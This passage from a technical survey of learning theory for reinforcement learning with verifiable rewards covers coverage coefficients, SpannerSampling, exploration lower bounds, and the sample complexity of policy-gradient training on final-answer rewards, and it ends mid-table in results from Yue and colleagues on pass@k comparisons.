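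A limited policy class can cause collapse even with exact gradients. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where the checker accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the second token, so it cannot copy the first token in general, but it can always write the same token three times. At $\beta=0.2$, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. The base model conditioned on correctness gives almost half its probability to the other six correct sequences.

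Dymetman blames the objective, because the same policy class contains distributions much closer to that ideal. But the closest one, measured by the KL divergence from the ideal to the policy, succeeds only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model. No policy in this class combines high success with the base model's variety, and a small $\beta$ favours success at the expense of variety.

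## Coverage: how likely the base model already is to succeed

The success probability $p_0$ is one measure of coverage, which is how much probability the base model already gives to the responses that training is meant to produce. Theorists measure coverage in several ways, and the results can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model.

### Measures of coverage

For a single prompt, the simplest measure is $p_0$ itself. A close relative is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent responses is correct. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p_0)^k$, so

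$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p_0)^k.$$

At $p_0=0.01$, pass@100 is 0.63. Average pass@k also depends on how success is spread across prompts. A model that solves each prompt 10% of the time has the same average success rate as one that solves half the prompts 20% of the time and the rest never, but pass@64 is 0.999 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

The coverage coefficient compares the base model with a target policy $\pi^*$:

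$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A learner that knows the ratios $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can sample from the target by drawing base responses and accepting each with probability $\pi^*/(C\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. On average, it needs $C$ draws per accepted response.

With a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty, the target is the reweighted base model from the last section. A correct response has the ratio $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=1-p_0+p_0e^{1/\beta}$, and a wrong one has $1/Z$. For a single prompt, therefore,

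$$C=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Dropping the term $1-p_0$ from the denominator shows that $C$ is at most $1/p_0$. The denominator is also at least 1, so $C$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. $C$ is always at least half the smaller of these two bounds.

| $p_0$ | $C$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $C$ at $\beta=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 957 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 22,000 | 1 million |
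| $10^{-12}$ | 22,000 | 67 billion |

A target can have a small coefficient and still perform poorly, because $C$ equals the target's success probability divided by $p_0$. For example, the target almost always fails at $\beta=0.1$ and $p_0=10^{-12}$.

With many prompts, the maximum runs over all of them, so one hopeless prompt can determine $C$. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the maximum with a distribution. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the target is at least $N$ times less likely under the model $\hat\pi$:

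$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

Lower is better. Suppose the target is the base model conditioned on being correct. Every correct response to prompt $x$ then has the ratio $1/p_0(x)$, and the profile is simply the fraction of prompts with $p_0(x)\le1/N$. (The likelihood quantile in the next section fixes the fraction of prompts and asks for the probability.)

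The profile predicts how well best-of-N sampling works, where we draw $N$ responses and keep one that passes. On a prompt with $p_0\le1/N$, all $N$ draws fail at least about 37% of the time when $N$ is large. On any other prompt, $5N$ draws all fail less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the shortfall of best-of-N is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

Consider a training set in which half the prompts have $p_0=0.2$, 40% have $p_0=0.01$ and 10% have $p_0=10^{-6}$:

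| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average success probability | 0.104 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.75 |
| Coverage profile at $N=10$ | 0.5 |
| Coverage profile at $N=1{,}000$ | 0.1 |
| Coverage coefficient as $\beta\to0$ | 1 million |

### Generating a response and checking it

A poor coverage coefficient could mean that learning requires many checks or many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count these separately. In their model, each sampling call returns one response and a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$. The learner doesn't have to submit every response to the checker, so it could generate a thousand responses and make only ten reward queries. A weak sampling oracle draws only from the base model, while a strong one can draw from any policy in the class.

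The policies are linear softmax policies built on the base model:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}.$$

Foster and colleagues assume that this class contains the KL-regularised optimum. The difference in reward between two responses is then a linear function of the difference in their features, with an unknown weight vector $\theta^*$. This is again the strong assumption that the features already encode which responses are correct.

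Under that assumption, it is possible to learn from few checks even when coverage is poor. If $d=100$ and the checker makes no errors, checking 101 well-chosen responses is enough to determine $\theta^*$, and therefore the reward of every other response, even if $p_0$ is $10^{-9}$. Choosing responses for the information their rewards provide is called active exploration. Foster and colleagues cite XPO, a 2024 algorithm by Xie and others, which comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum using on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward queries, regardless of coverage. But no one knew how to run it in polynomial time.

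Passive exploration means sampling from the current policy and learning from whatever it produces, as PPO does. For one such method, online DPO, Xie and others proved that the number of reward queries can be as large as the smaller of $C$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, for rewards between 0 and 1. Online DPO queries the reward for every response it samples, so the number of sampling calls can be just as large.

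### A hidden answer

Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the sampling requirement in general. In their example, there is one prompt, and the base model gives nearly all its probability to a worthless response and a tiny probability $q$ to the single correct one. The correct response's feature vector is an unknown unit vector $\theta^*$, and every other response's feature vector is zero, so the learner gets no information about $\theta^*$ until it finds the correct response.

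A strong oracle lets the learner try other policies. Sampling from $\pi_\theta$ multiplies the odds of the correct response by $e^{\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle/\beta}$. If $\theta$ is a random unit vector, the inner product exceeds $\beta$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2d/2}$, and below that level the odds grow by at most a factor of $e$. The theorem concludes that a learner must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or make at least a constant times

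$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C^*\big\}$$

sampling calls, where $C^*$ is the largest coverage coefficient the problem allows.

The values are smaller than the formula suggests. At $\beta=0.1$, the middle term is 148, although $C$ can reach 22,000. With 4,096 features, the bound is largest at $\beta=1/16$, where it is about 3,000, and it falls to about 1 at $\beta=0.001$. When the penalty is that weak, even the small chance alignment between two random directions can multiply the odds of the correct response by millions. A learner that can sample only from the base model cannot use this alignment and needs about $1/q$ draws in any dimension.

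### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses few reward queries, and its number of sampling calls is proportional to $C$. It needs only the weak oracle.

1. Draw a pair of responses from the base model and compute the difference $v$ between their features. Its novelty is $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, where $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of $uu^\top$ over the differences $u$ stored so far.
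2. If the novelty exceeds a threshold $\nu$, check both responses, store the pair and move to the next prompt. Otherwise discard the pair unchecked and draw again, up to a fixed number of times.
3. After enough prompts, estimate $\theta^*$ by least squares from the rewards of all checked pairs.
4. Draw one response from the base model and another from a truncated policy. This policy reweights the base model by the estimated rewards, but treats the estimated difference between the two responses as zero if its novelty exceeds $\nu$. Check both responses, add them to the data and return to step 3.

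The final policy is a random choice among the truncated policies of the run.

The threshold keeps the number of checks low because only a limited number of directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be novel. With $d=100$, $\nu=0.5$, the identity matrix as the starting $\Sigma$, and differences of length at most 1, the algorithm can store at most about 2,650 pairs, even if it draws billions.

Truncation keeps the number of samples low. Without it, a wrong estimate of $\theta^*$ could favour responses that the base model almost never writes. The algorithm sets $\nu$ so that any reward difference it keeps has an error of at most about $\beta$, which changes a response's weight by at most a factor of about $e$. For most prompts, the truncated policy therefore stays within a constant times $C$ of the base model, so the algorithm can sample from it by accepting or rejecting the base model's responses.

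For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

$$\frac{d^2}{\beta\,\min(\varepsilon,\beta)}\ \text{reward queries}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C}{\beta^2}\times(\text{reward queries})^2\ \text{sampling calls}.$$

The number of reward queries does not depend on coverage, and the number of sampling calls grows only linearly with $C$. In this sense the algorithm matches the lower bound. It is impractical, though. With $d=100$, $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $p_0=0.1$, the formulas give a million reward queries and $10^{15}$ samples, compared with 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run. Even after training, each answer from the final policy takes on the order of $C$ base samples, whereas ordinary RLVR changes the network so that one sample is enough.

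### Exploration through the training loss alone

XPO and similar methods add a term to the training loss so that the policy itself generates more novel responses. Every response they check is therefore sampled from some policy $\pi_\theta$ in the class. Foster and colleagues call such exploration proper. They prove that no proper algorithm can combine a polynomial number of reward queries with a running time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, whereas SpannerSampling achieves both. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

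The proof encodes a logic problem in the features, where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible and each clause requires a few variables to take particular values. Each clause corresponds to a response, and $\theta^*$ encodes the best assignment. Unless $\theta$ satisfies a large share of the clauses, $\pi_\theta$ puts nearly all its probability on an empty response that provides no information. A proper learner must therefore come close to solving the problem before it can generate anything worth checking. SpannerSampling avoids this by choosing which base samples to check and by sampling from truncated policies that lie outside the class.

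### When token-level coverage is enough

A response can be very unlikely even if none of its tokens is. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient $C_{\text{tok}}$ as the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base model's for any next token after any partial response. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of 1,000 tokens, $C_{\text{tok}}$ is 2, while the coefficient for whole responses is $2^{1000}$, about $10^{301}$.

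The multi-turn version of SpannerSampling works backwards from the last token and restarts generation from stored partial responses. The computation it needs is polynomial in $C_{\text{tok}}$, the response length and $d$. It requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every token, and a linear reward does not guarantee this.

For a 0/1 reward, token-level coverage depends on how much a single token can raise the chance of success. Let $p(s)$ be the base model's chance of success after a partial response $s$, and let $Z(s)=1-p(s)+p(s)e^{1/\beta}$. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of a token $a$ by $Z(sa)/Z(s)$. When $\beta$ is small, this is close to $p(sa)/p(s)$, the factor by which the token improves the chance of success. A problem with $p_0=10^{-6}$ may require 20 choices with even odds, in which case each right choice only doubles the chance of success. But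 if it requires one rare idea that a single token introduces, $C_{\text{tok}}$ is about a million, which is no better than coverage measured over whole responses.

Checkers that look only at the final answer can also make $C_{\text{tok}}$ very large, because the maximum covers every partial response, including bad ones. After a wrong derivation, the base model may give the correct final number a probability of $10^{-9}$, but writing that number would still earn the full reward. At $\beta=0.04$, this one case makes $C_{\text{tok}}$ about a billion.

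### How pretraining builds coverage

Next-token training minimises cross-entropy, so one might expect a lower loss to mean better coverage. Chen and colleagues show that the connection is loose. In general,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training text. The KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10, and for $N=1{,}000$ the bound is 1.7, which is useless for a probability.

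Actual coverage can be much better than the KL divergence suggests. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.001 and the training set has 500 examples. With probability 0.61, none of them contains the outcome, and the best-fitting model then gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model leaves only 0.1% of the data distribution uncovered.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues generalises this. For a linear autoregressive model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the uncovered fraction shrinks roughly like $d/n$, almost regardless of response length. This follows from the logarithmic loss. Each training example that the model makes $N$ times too unlikely lowers its log-likelihood by $\log N$, so a model with many such examples cannot be the best fit. The theorem applies to the exact best fit. With one pass of stochastic gradient descent, the uncovered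 fraction can depend on response length again, but normalising the gradient removes this dependence.

In experiments on a graph-search task, the KL divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one to sample from repeatedly. It is less clear whether that checkpoint is also a worse start for GRPO, because the best-of-N theorem does not cover GRPO. The guarantee is relative to the training text, so it gives no assurance on tasks whose solutions the text lacks.

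### The token budget

A base model's $p_0$ also depends on how long it may write. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe this with the relative budget $\xi=H/\mathbb{E}[T]$, where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens and $T$ is the number the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. In their worked example, a problem requires $K$ insights that arrive at random, so $T$ has a gamma distribution. The success probabilities are then:

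| Relative budget $\xi$ | $K=1$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.995 |

For a problem that takes ten insights, increasing the budget from half the average solution length to the average length raises $p_0$ from 0.03 to 0.54.

Wachi and colleagues derive how many samples are enough to guarantee an improvement in one iteration. When $\xi$ is small, this number scales as the success probability to the power $-3/2$, so making success 100 times rarer requires 1,000 times as many samples. The number is smallest near $\xi=1$ and rises again for large $\xi$, where the gain per iteration also shrinks. They assume a reward that is higher for earlier solutions and leave the plain 0/1 reward as an open problem.

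They also trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO at different token limits. Accuracy was negligible when $\xi$ was far below 1, rose sharply near 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. These results fit the theory, but they do not separate the token limit's effect on learning from its direct effect on accuracy, because a response cut off before its answer fails however good the model is.

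### Do worst-case bounds describe real tasks?

The hidden answer in Foster and colleagues' proof works like a password: a nearly correct guess gives no hint. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, methods learned on easy problems help with harder ones, and long problems break into parts. A lower bound that holds over all reward functions has to cover password-like tasks, so it may greatly overstate the difficulty of tasks with more structure.

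Recent theory supports this objection. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies deterministic models in which the base model gives the target solution to each prompt a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{seq}}$. Sampling on every training prompt until a correct solution appears takes on the order of $d\,C_{\text{seq}}/\varepsilon$ responses to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the model class. The paper's algorithm repeatedly trains new models on prompts that the earlier ones tend to get wrong, and combines their answers by vote. This reduces the number of responses to about $d\,C_{\text{seq}}+d/\varepsilon$. With $d=100$, $C_{\text{seq}}=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the algorithm needs 110,000 responses instead of 10 million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

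The learner still needs more samples when coverage is poor, but it no longer needs those extra samples again for each gain in accuracy. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) goes further by splitting long problems into shorter ones that the learner generates itself. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.1, it solves the whole problem once in ten billion attempts but a single step about once in ten. Splitting the problem reduces the number of attempts only if there is some way to check the steps.

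However, a task's structure does not always remove the dependence on the base model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a simple task in which always choosing the right subtask earns the full reward and always choosing the opposite one earns it half the time. Training succeeds if the base model is likely enough to choose the right subtask, and otherwise gets stuck at the inferior solution. Whatever the task's structure, if every sampled response to a prompt fails, GRPO can improve on that prompt only by training on other prompts.

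Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested a simplified form of these ideas on real models. They generated a large pool of responses to each problem and used the model's internal activations as features to pick a varied subset for checking. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, but it did not reduce the number of responses that had to be generated. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, as expected if their features contain little information about correctness.

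They then added a novelty bonus to GRPO's reward while training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the resulting model's pass@80 matched the pass@256 of a model trained with plain GRPO. A reward bonus encourages exploration through the training loss, an approach that Foster and colleagues proved inefficient in the worst case. The bonus still helped here, which suggests that these mathematics problems are easier to explore than the logic puzzles in the proof.

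## Sample complexity of policy gradient from final-answer rewards

SpannerSampling has known sample and reward-query complexity, but it is very different from how language models are trained. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyze the same quantities for updates close to REINFORCE. They show that the complexity depends on how likely the base model is to write the correct response. On prompts where that likelihood is negligible, the number of queries can grow exponentially with response length, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

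### A linear model with one correct answer

In their model, each prompt $x$ has exactly one correct response $y^*(x)$, which consists of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. A fixed feature map $\phi$ turns the prompt and a partial response into a vector of length at most 1, and the model scores each possible next token with a linear function of these features:

$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\propto e^{\langle w,\,\phi(x,y_{<i},y_i)\rangle}.$$

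In a transformer, $\phi$ would be everything below the last layer. Training changes only the weight vector $w$.

The main assumption is a margin. Some vector $w^*$ of length 1 scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than every other token, as long as all the tokens so far are correct:

$$\langle w^*,\phi(x,y^*_{<i},y^*_i)\rangle\ \ge\ \langle w^*,\phi(x,y^*_{<i},y)\rangle+\gamma\qquad\text{for every }y\ne y_i^* .$$

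Multiplying $w^*$ by a large number makes the correct response to every prompt almost certain, so the best achievable success probability is 1.

At each step the algorithm draws a prompt $x_t$, samples a response $y_t$ from a sampling policy $q_t$, and updates

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t\,r_t\,\nabla\log p_{w_t}(y_t\mid x_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the 0/1 reward. A wrong response changes nothing. The sampling policy can be the base model, the current model or a mixture. When it differs from the current model, the true policy gradient would need the same probability ratio as GRPO's objective, but the main theorems leave this weight out. (A later section covers the clipped version.) If $q_t$ is always the base model, the algorithm is simply supervised training on the base model's own correct answers.

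Leaving out the weight also removes the factor of $p$ that slows the exact policy gradient on hard prompts. A single success then changes the model's parameters a lot, and the only remaining delay is the time it takes to sample one.

### Why a 0/1 reward makes the problem convex

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu get around the non-concavity of expected reward with a simple observation. An update happens only when $r_t=1$, and then the sampled response must be $y^*(x_t)$. So every update is a gradient descent step on

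$$\ell_t(w)=-r_t\log p_w\big(y^*(x_t)\mid x_t\big),$$

and this function is convex, because the log-probability of a token is a linear score minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

Standard theory for online gradient descent then applies. Take any fixed vector $v$. Expanding the squared distance to $v$ after one step and using convexity gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-v\|^2\le\|w_t-v\|^2-2\eta\big(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(v)\big)+\eta^2\|\nabla\ell_t(w_t)\|^2 .$$

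Each token adds at most 1 to the curvature of the loss, so the total curvature is at most $N$, and this implies $\|\nabla\ell_t\|^2\le2N\ell_t$. With $\eta=1/(2N)$, adding up the inequality over $T$ steps from $w_0=0$ gives

$$\sum_{t<T}\ell_t(w_t)\le2N\|v\|^2+2\sum_{t<T}\ell_t(v).$$

Now let $v=Rw^*$. By the margin assumption, each $\ell_t(v)$ is at most $Nke^{-R\gamma}$. Choosing $R=\log(kT\gamma^2)/\gamma$ makes the right-hand side about $N/\gamma^2$, up to squared logarithms. This limits how many times the model can assign very low probability to a correct answer during training, and the limit grows with $T$ only through the squared logarithms.

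A success on prompt $x$ arrives with probability $q_t(y^*(x)\mid x)$. If that is at least $\alpha$, the expected loss that enters the sum is at least $\alpha$ times the true loss $-\log p_w(y^*(x)\mid x)$, which is in turn at least the failure probability. Dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the theorem. Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the share of prompts on which the sampling policy keeps the correct response at probability $\alpha$ or more throughout training. Averaged over those prompts, the failure probability is at most of order

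$$\frac{N}{\pi_\alpha\,\alpha\,\gamma^2\,T}.$$

The guarantee applies to the average of the weights over the run.

An adaptive learning rate removes the factor $N$. The constant rate of $1/(2N)$ has to be safe for a response whose tokens are all uncertain, and it is needlessly small for one the model has nearly learned. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu instead use

$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{4+2\,\|\nabla\log p_{w_t}(y_t\mid x_t)\|}.$$

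No step is then longer than one half, and the rate rises towards $1/4$ as the gradient shrinks. With $N=20$, that is ten times the constant rate. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is never longer than twice the loss itself. It now controls only the smaller of the loss and 1, but a failure probability never exceeds 1 anyway. When the bound on $\alpha$ holds for all prompts, reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about

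$$T\approx\frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon}$$

steps, and the guarantee is for the model at a randomly chosen step.

For $\alpha=0.01$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives 20 million steps, but it leaves out constants and logarithms. The explicit bound in the proof, which includes them, guarantees this error only after about 400 billion steps when $k=10$ and $N=20$. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of steps scales, but not for choosing the length of a run.

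Sampling uniformly, without a base model, corresponds to $\alpha=k^{-N}$. The expected number of mistakes over a whole run is then at most about $k^N/\gamma^2$, even if an adversary picks the prompts. For single-token answers the bound becomes $k/\gamma^2$, which settles a question from 2019 about whether an algorithm with updates that take little compute could make so few mistakes.

Sampling from the current policy is closest to ordinary RLVR, but the theory is weakest for this case. The likelihood $\alpha$ now depends on the policy being trained, and the convexity argument doesn't rule out a fall in $\alpha$ during training. For a small learning rate, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, with probability at least $J_0-\delta$, a randomly chosen prompt ends with success probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Here $J_0$ is the base model's average success and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The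 number of steps is polynomial in $N$, $1/\gamma$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\varepsilon$. If the base model solves every prompt half the time, the theorem guarantees that nearly half the prompts end up almost always solved, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement in average success.

### Searching only when the model fails

One success costs about $1/\alpha$ samples, and the algorithm above pays this price at every useful step. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reduce it with a form of best-of-$m$ sampling:

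1. Sample one response from the current model and check it. If it is correct, use it for the update.
2. Otherwise, draw up to $m$ responses from an even mixture of the base model and the uniform distribution, checking each, and stop at the first correct one.

With $m=1/\alpha$, the search finds the correct response at least 39% of the time on any prompt where the base model gives that response a likelihood of $\alpha$ or more. Each step therefore succeeds with constant probability, and about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ steps are enough.

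The saving in reward queries comes from the order of the two stages. The expensive search runs only when the current model fails, and the model fails only about $1/\gamma^2$ times over the whole run, apart from logarithms. The total number of queries is thus about

$$\frac{m}{\gamma^2}+\frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

In the example with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this takes 200,000 gradient steps and 1.2 million queries instead of 20 million, because the two terms are now added rather than multiplied.

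### The likelihood quantile

A real training set has no single $\alpha$. To bring the average error below $\varepsilon$, a learner can afford to ignore the hardest prompts as long as they make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. What matters is the likelihood on the hardest prompt it cannot ignore. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the likelihood quantile of the base model $q$:

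$$\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x\big[q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\big]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The function $\mathcal Q_q$ is the inverse of the coverage profile. The results above hold with $\alpha$ replaced by $\mathcal Q_q$ evaluated at a point slightly below $\varepsilon$. If $1/\mathcal Q_q$ exceeds $k^N$, uniform guessing needs fewer samples, and $k^N$ replaces $1/\mathcal Q_q$ in the bounds.

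Take ten equally common kinds of prompt, with $k=10$ and $N=20$, so that every answer is in effect a 20-digit number. Suppose the base model's likelihoods on them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.01, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-20}$. Its average success probability is 0.49. With $\gamma=0.01$, and without constants or logarithms, the costs are:

| Target error $\varepsilon$ | Kinds it can ignore | $\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)$ | Queries, one per step | Queries, best-of-$m$ |
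|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.2 | 140,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.01 | 4 million | 1 million |
| 0.15 | 1 | $10^{-6}$ | $7\times10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.05 | 0 | $10^{-20}$ | $2\times10^{25}$ | $10^{24}$ |

The 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run would be enough to cut the error from 0.51 to 0.25 under either method. The next cut requires 10,000 times as many responses as the first, and the one after that is infeasible.

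### The barrier at the base model's own error

For a base model trained on labelled examples, the theory predicts the error level at which the quantile drops sharply, whereas with made-up likelihoods the drop can be anywhere. Stochastic gradient descent on $n$ correct responses, with a similar adaptive learning rate, reaches an error of about $1/(\gamma^2n)$. At error levels well above this, most prompts have a high likelihood and the quantile is close to 1. Below it, the guarantee on the quantile no longer holds, leaving only the uniform distribution's value of $k^{-N}$.

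With $\gamma=0.01$ and a million labelled examples, the base model's error is about 0.01. Another million examples would halve this error, while halving it from final-answer rewards alone could take on the order of $k^N/\gamma^2=10^{24}$ reward queries.

This could reflect an inefficient algorithm, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove lower bounds. In their hard problem, each prompt has its own set of features and a randomly drawn answer. Learning about one prompt therefore reveals nothing about another, and the learner has to guess. If the answer is drawn uniformly from $M$ candidates, any strategy with $l$ guesses fails with probability at least $(M-l)/M$.

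The margin limits how many such prompts can exist. The vector $w^*$ must have a component of size $\gamma$ for each token of each answer, and its total length is 1, so the answers can contain at most about $1/\gamma^2$ tokens in total. The paper's construction uses a quarter of these tokens for prompts whose answer could be any of the $k^N$ responses. With $\gamma=0.01$, $N=20$ and $k=10$, that gives 125 prompts, each with a random 20-digit number as its answer. Finding all the answers takes about $6\times10^{21}$ checks on average, or about 200 million years at a million checks per second.

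The theorem shows that, in general, a learner needs at least about $1/(\gamma^2\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon))$ reward queries and $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts, up to logarithms and a factor for answer length. Best-of-$m$ matches these bounds. If the learner may check only one response per prompt, the bound rises to $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon\,\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon))$, which the simpler algorithm matches. So within this model, no baseline, advantage estimator or exploration bonus can improve the worst case by much.

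A further theorem shows that, for linear autoregressive models, better pre-training cannot guarantee a better quantile from the same data. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, there are problems on which every pre-training method leaves $\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)\le k^{-N}$. In the proof, the correct answer to each prompt is either the token 1 repeated $N$ times or the token 2 repeated $N$ times. The features depend only on the prompt and the latest token, and every other token's features lie halfway between those of 1 and 2. The product of the probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 is then at most $1/k^2$ for any weights, so one of the two answers has a likelihood of at most $k^{-N}$. On a prompt missing from the training data, this unlikely answer is the correct one at least half the time.

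This proof depends heavily on its choice of features. A model that could copy its own first token would give each of the two answers a probability of one half, and a learner with knowledge of the features could try both. The hard problem with random answers is more convincing because it rules out both workarounds. If a prompt is missing from the labelled data, no pre-training method can predict its random answer, and checking answers to other prompts doesn't help. The barrier does hold for that problem, though for 20-token answers it appears with about a twentieth as many labelled examples.

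### What the premises leave out

The assumption of a single correct response is the furthest from practice. Taken literally, it puts every long solution out of reach, since the probability of any exact 1,000-token text is negligible even when the model solves the problem most of the time. The paper's own experiment with a real model treats $\alpha$ as the success probability instead, but the proof doesn't support that reading. If two next tokens can both lead to accepted responses, the margin condition would require each to outscore the other, which is impossible. The loss also no longer measures failure. With 100 places where either of two wordings would do, a perfect model that uses both equally has a loss of $100\log2\approx69$ on every correct answer. The bound on the total loss, which the rest of the proof depends on, therefore no longer holds.

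Separability means that a linear function of the features picks the right token at every step of every solution. Like the realisability assumptions in earlier sections, separability leaves most of the difficulty of reasoning to the features $\phi$. It also excludes noisy or ambiguous answers, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu name as an open problem.

The loss is convex because the features are frozen. RLVR usually updates all the layers of a network, so the features of an unsolved prompt can change while the model trains on solved ones. The analysis does not cover these changes, which could help the model solve hard prompts or hurt performance on those already solved.

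The fourth premise is that prompts have no features in common, which prevents transfer between them even though the linear model uses the same $w$ for all prompts. When prompts do share features, training can require far fewer samples than the lower bound suggests. Suppose the model guesses uniformly on a hard prompt with $k=10$ and $N=20$, so that its likelihood is $10^{-20}$. If training on easier prompts teaches it to pick each token correctly with probability 0.9, its likelihood on the hard prompt rises to $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$ without any success on that prompt during training.

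*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the new abilities of RLVR models to modest improvements in each reasoning step, learned on solvable problems. Success falls exponentially with the length of a reasoning chain, so these improvements can let a model solve problems it previously could not. The theorem by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu does not contradict this explanation, because it is a worst-case result, like the lower bound of Foster and colleagues.

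### Sampling trained models many times

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They sampled 64 responses per problem from each model and used the fraction correct as the likelihood. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile at larger values of $\varepsilon$, but both quantiles were zero when $\varepsilon$ was below some threshold. They concluded that post-training did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

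But 64 samples, like the 50 in Mroueh's experiment, are too few to distinguish a hard prompt from one the model cannot solve, because at a success probability of 0.01, all 64 attempts fail about 53% of the time. Qwen3-8B's developers also relied heavily on distillation (training on the outputs of larger models), so the model is not a product of RLVR alone.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with a broader comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 times per problem, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, and the tasks included mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere between tens and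 hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at pass@128.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures over the run (all figures in %):

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
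|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

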